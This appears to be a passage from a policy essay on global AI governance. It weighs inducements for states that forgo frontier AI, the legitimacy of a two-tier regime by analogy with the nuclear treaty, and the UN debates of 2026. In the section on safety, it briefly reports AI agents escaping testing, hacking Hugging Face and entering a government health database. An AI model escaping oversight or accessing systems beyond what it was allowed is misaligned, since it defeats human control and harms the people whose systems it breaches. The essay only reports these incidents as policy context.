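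The closest proposal is probably the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which would link rules to benefits by combining shared evaluation of frontier models with wider access to AI.

Another objection to capacity building is that it could deepen dependence. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* makes this argument about the UN's approach, which it says treats adopting AI as a precondition for development. A supplier trying to enforce restraint might welcome that dependence, as American officials did when Taiwan relied on US reactor fuel. But Malawi has no frontier programme to restrain, so this would be a poor reason to make its clinics dependent on a foreign model.

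### Do states without a frontier programme need an inducement?

Most of them would probably join without payment, but their cooperation could still matter in three ways.

Developing countries have voting power at the UN, where a bloc of 134 negotiates together on AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. That is more than two-thirds of the 193 members. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Scientific Panel's members by 117 votes to 2 (South Centre, 2026). Such votes cannot bind the United States or China. They would matter more inside an AI agency if members elected its board and the board decided whether a state had broken the rules. Developing countries on the IAEA's board held up the nuclear fuel bank, and on an AI agency's board they could hold up an inspection in the same way.

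Enforcement also depends on countries that have no interest in building the technology. A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, which had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no weapons programme. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to control such exports, and richer countries have since helped others train customs officers and write the necessary laws. Under an AI agreement, countries would need similar help to stop smugglers from sending chips through ports where nobody checks. Such capacity building would directly support restraint and probably cost far less than a national computing programme.

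Finally, a country without AI companies can host a foreign company's data centre. Developing countries, including middle-income ones, now receive about 40 percent of new foreign investment projects in data centres, according to the World Bank. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a geothermal-powered site in Kenya that would start at 100 MW and could grow to 1 GW. By Leicht's estimate of how much power advanced chips need, 100 MW could run around 50,000 of them, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months. A developer that faced strict limits at home would have good reason to look for such a host.

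Those host governments do need an inducement, because they could lose investment, jobs and tax revenue by allowing inspections of data centres or refusing to host them. The payment should depend on which data centres they open to inspectors or turn away. General AI aid is a poor fit, because cutting off an AI maths tutor that costs $5 a pupil would hurt children and do little to deter a government that expects a billion-dollar project.

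## Could a two-tier AI regime be legitimate?

A two-tier regime permits some states what it forbids to the rest. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created one, and a nonproliferation bargain on AI would create another unless the frontier states also stopped the activities it restricts. Benefits may persuade a government to join, but if its voters or successors think the rules are unjust, a later government has a respectable reason to leave. India made the best-known complaint about the injustice of a two-tier regime in 1998.

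### India's case against "nuclear apartheid"

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee who became foreign minister that December, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an article in *Foreign Affairs* (Singh, 1998). He began with the nuclear powers' own reasoning. Western governments kept their weapons because they believed in deterrence, so Singh asked why deterrence should not work for India. He also asked why, if the weapons were a currency of international power, India should devalue its own.

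Singh's complaint went beyond the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States protected Japan, South Korea, Australasia and the Americas, a wider security framework covered Europe and Russia, and China had its own bomb. Singh said only Africa and southern Asia were left without such protection, and he called these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". On this view, Japan would count as privileged even though it has no bomb.

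Singh also objected that the division had become permanent. He wrote that India could have lived with leaving its ability to build weapons unused as long as nobody had formally legitimised other countries' weapons, but the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 legitimised them. He argued that the privileged states also broke the rules without penalty, accusing China of helping Pakistan build its bomb and the United States of tolerating it. He called the 1996 test-ban treaty coercive because it could not take effect unless India joined. An AI agreement that could not take effect until certain named countries joined would invite the same complaint.

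Singh demanded that either every state disarm or every state have equal security. India's nuclear tests instead gave it something closer to membership in the group of nuclear powers, without changing the position of the other states in the lower tier.

One South Asian critic, writing in the regional magazine Himal, replied that India had been safer before the tests than a decade earlier, because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. India's own doctrine had also called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributed the decision both to a consensus that the weapons were essential to security and to a widespread public desire for international recognition. If recognition was part of the motive, no amount of reactor fuel would have persuaded India to give up the weapons.

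Thomas Graham, who led American efforts at the 1995 conference, defended the treaty on safety grounds. Graham and Shaw (1998) credited its extension partly to the view that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. On that view, states without nuclear weapons also benefit from the rule against acquiring them.

"Apartheid" is too strong a word, because India could refuse to sign, and did, whereas Black South Africans had no vote on the laws that restricted them. But Singh was right that a country under American protection gave up much less by signing than India would have.

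### What do critics of AI inequality object to?

Similar complaints about AI combine several grievances, including exclusion from the technology. The Diplomat (2025) described the Biden administration's tiered chip rule as a "two-tiered world order" in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* argued that American chip controls aimed mainly at China could also affect developing countries. Delegates at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 warned that advanced computing could become concentrated in rich economies (Chen 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access to avoid*). According to CSIS's *An Open Door*, developing countries fear "digital colonialism" if they can neither adapt existing models nor build their own.

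*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, adds the grievance of a country that has been under American nuclear sanctions. It argues that the United States leased its nuclear expertise rather than sharing it, and asks whether the Global South will own AI or rent it. Its main evidence that a supplier can cut off access is the American order that suspended two Anthropic models in June.

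Other critics care more about who profits. Companies train models on writing, images and speech from all over the world, and hire workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines to label data. A column in the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026) objected to developing countries becoming mere consumers of foreign technology or suppliers of raw data to overseas companies. Wiaterek and Snoeij think that even the phrase "benefit sharing" hides the fact that the profits come from extraction.

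The columnist also wanted developing countries to help set international standards. ORF America makes a related point about American export rulings, which affect people and industries worldwide even though those people cannot vote in American elections.

A nonproliferation bargain could do much to share profits and decision-making by giving shares in AI companies and votes in an AI agency to states that agree not to build frontier models. It could also let those states adapt existing models to their own languages. But a government that wants to build frontier models itself would be dissatisfied whatever else it received.

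### The UN debates of September 2026

Delegations mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's high-level meetings, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On September 23, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

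Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing (Reuters, in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). A nonproliferation bargain would offer her government more or less the role she rejected, with guaranteed use of other countries' technology. Giving developing countries a larger part in writing the standards would be easier.

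The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. He also said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could*, 2026), but that offer included neither restraint nor a vote. In June another American official, Jacob Helberg, had urged governments to seek "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, instead of trying to control every layer of the technology (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026), although within days his government and China announced their channel for handling AI incidents.

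China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke up for the countries that feel excluded. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). He said that exclusive technology blocs help certain large powers monopolise their advantages (每日经济新闻, *中方强调AI发展不应政治化*, 2026). He also said that every state has the right to choose its own AI technology, and that developing countries should have more say in UN-led governance (Xinhua's Chinese-language account). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China did not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

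China gives up little by taking this position as long as nobody asks it to accept limits. It is in the upper tier of the nuclear treaty and would be in the upper tier of an AI treaty too. Three weeks after the speech, its commerce ministry proposed export controls of its own. But China has called AI the common property of humanity, so it would find it awkward to sign an agreement that reserved frontier AI for itself and the United States, unless the other states received a lot in return.

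Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, wanted a single set of global standards, which differs from separate rules for two classes of state. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between a few countries and the rest. His remedy was more open-source AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). That would reduce the asymmetry by speeding up the spread that a nonproliferation agreement tries to prevent.

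### Would forgoing states consent freely?

A government that has agreed to unequal rules has less reason to complain about them, but its consent means little if refusing would have ruined the country. International law sets a low bar for valid consent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. When governments negotiated the convention in 1968 and 1969, developing countries tried to extend this rule to economic and political pressure, but won only a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A state that signed to escape a chip embargo would therefore be bound, though it might not be if others had threatened to bomb its data centres.

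A fairer test compares a state's position after joining with its position before anyone proposed the agreement. In the earlier participation example, a state valued joining at 65 and staying out at 70, so it refused. Suppose suppliers now ban AI sales to non-members, which cuts the value of staying out to 50. The state signs, but it is 5 worse off than before the agreement was proposed. A side payment worth 5 would make up the loss. Trade bans and the other most effective ways of getting states to join also make their consent less free.

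Suppliers could reduce the pressure by banning only the chips and services needed to train frontier models and letting non-members keep buying ordinary AI for schools and hospitals. That would weaken the incentive to join, but mostly for countries that couldn't build frontier AI anyway. States that forgo frontier AI should also help draft the rules, which would answer part of Wagner's complaint without reducing safety much.

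### Would the worse-off gain?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. He meant this principle for a single society and did not extend it to relations between states. If it were applied to AI agreements, a two-tier regime would be just only if poorer countries did better under it than under any workable set of equal rules.

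In judging whether a two-tier regime is legitimate, only the benefits that the bargain adds should count, such as cheaper access, reserved computing power or a lower risk of disaster. Reuters cited an IMF estimate that AI could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 percent over a decade under the right conditions. But that gain comes from using AI, which a country can do without a treaty.

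A bargain might also have to make up for losses caused by AI. The United Nations University argues that AI and automation are closing the usual routes out of poverty by reducing the value of cheap labour, factory exports, and services such as call centres and data entry. If that is right, a fixed annual payment would soon be too small, which strengthens the case for paying in company shares.

Rawls's test also raises the question of who inside a country receives the benefit, which treaties usually avoid. A dictator could accept data centres in return for restraint and use them to watch his opponents. Some of the access should therefore go directly to named hospitals, schools and laboratories, even if the signatory government would prefer to control it.

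### Would everyone be safer?

Safety is probably the best reason for unequal rules, but how good it is depends on who causes the danger. Suppose that twelve states develop frontier AI, and that each has an independent 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.70.

If ten of the states stop, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18. This large reduction benefits those ten states too.

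However, the ten would probably have weaker models than the two leaders. If each of the ten had only a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk from all twelve would be about 26 percent, and stopping the ten would only reduce it to about 18 percent. Most of the risk would then come from the two states the agreement allowed to continue. The ten might add more risk than these figures suggest if they neglected safety, or if competition from them made the leaders rush.

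Recent accidents fit the second calculation better. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia has no frontier developer, so its restraint could not have prevented the breach.

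A regime that claims to protect everyone would therefore have to bind the frontier states. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked the Council for licensing of frontier AI. Dario Amodei proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and notice of serious incidents. Inspectors should have at least as much access in the frontier states as elsewhere, which would reverse the practice in nuclear inspections.

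Another useful duty comes from space law. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris across northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. A similar rule for AI would make frontier states bear more of the cost of their accidents, though no payment could make up for a catastrophe.

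An agreement would also need a way to punish a frontier state that broke its obligations. The IAEA refers serious breaches to the Security Council, whose permanent membership, as the Stimson Center points out, still reflects the world of 1945. Both the United States and China can veto the Council's decisions. An AI agreement could instead let an independent panel suspend the forgoing states' obligations if a frontier state broke its own. This would be risky because it would allow more AI development, but it would give the panel's findings some force.

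### Is the inequality temporary?

Unequal rules are easier to accept if they will end, but American policy gives other governments little reason to expect that. The administration's 2025 AI plan, as quoted in the *Express Tribune* essay, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, which approved of Kratsios's speech to the Security Council that year, paraphrases him as saying that the United States would lead the world in AI "in perpetuity". That phrase is the commentator's, but other governments could easily have understood the speech the same way.

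An expiry date is simple, but it might arrive before anyone knows how to build frontier AI safely. A safety test avoids that problem, but the frontier states would hold most of the evidence and could keep finding reasons to wait. The restriction could instead lapse after, say, five years unless majorities of both frontier and forgoing states vote to extend it. This would give forgoing states leverage at every renewal, which non-nuclear states lost when the Nonproliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995. The Montreal Protocol's fund has a similar voting rule. Seven developed and seven developing countries run it, and if they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group.

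Expiry alone would not restore equality. If the value of the best model doubles every year, then after a state has stopped development for five years, the best model will be worth 32 times as much as when it stopped. Forgoing states would regain a right they could no longer use unless the agreement also handed over technology when it ended, or released older models on a schedule in the meantime.

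### Unequal rules or unrestricted spread?

Defenders of a two-tier regime can fairly point out that the current arrangement is also unequal. The United States and China already control most of the computing power behind frontier AI, owe other countries almost nothing, and can cut them off at will. Under an unequal treaty, states that agree not to build frontier AI could gain inspections, compensation and votes that they lack today. Unrestricted spread would let a few middle powers build frontier AI. A country as poor as Malawi would gain little from the same freedom because it couldn't afford to use it, and it would face more states able to cause a disaster.

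One argument against a two-tier regime is that it would leave forgoing states dominated, even if they were treated well. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls people dominated if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. A forgoing state with excellent hosted AI in every hospital would still be dominated if the US government could switch it off. The arrangement would also become harder to leave the longer it lasted. The frontier states would grow richer and better armed, and could reinterpret their duties once nobody was able to object. The treaty would also make their position more respectable, as Singh said the 1995 extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear weapons.

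The weight of these arguments depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe seems. If a dozen frontier developers would bring a 70 percent chance of disaster, a government should probably accept some domination to avoid it. If the two leaders cause most of the risk, a government that accepted domination would give up its independence for a modest gain in safety. In either case, a regime with enforceable duties on the frontier states, votes for the others and a default expiry is much easier to defend than one without them. The American position at the Security Council ruled out most of these features.

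### What if the frontier states stop too?

A halt that covered everyone, such as the one in the MIRI draft, would come much closer to what Singh demanded. The states causing most of the danger would stop as well, so the safety argument would no longer depend on trusting them. The gap would also stop growing, which would make it easier to believe that the restriction was temporary.

The same rule can still leave states in very different positions. American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained, which are more capable than anything the draft would let another country train. The draft also has the United States and China each check compliance independently, a power no other government would have.

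The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty shows that limits can cause resentment even when they bind every party. It capped the total tonnage of large warships in a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain and 3 for Japan, with less for France and Italy. Japan could not have won an unlimited building race against the United States, so the treaty arguably helped it. But many Japanese officers saw the ratio as an insult, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

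A halt on AI would freeze such a ratio in place, even though the treaty would not specify one. Frontier states could soften this by guaranteeing other members use of the existing models and letting their inspectors help check American and Chinese data centres. The members would also have to settle who decides when training can resume. If the United States and China could decide that alone, both would restart with the best models, the most chips and the most experienced researchers, which would immediately restore the two tiers.
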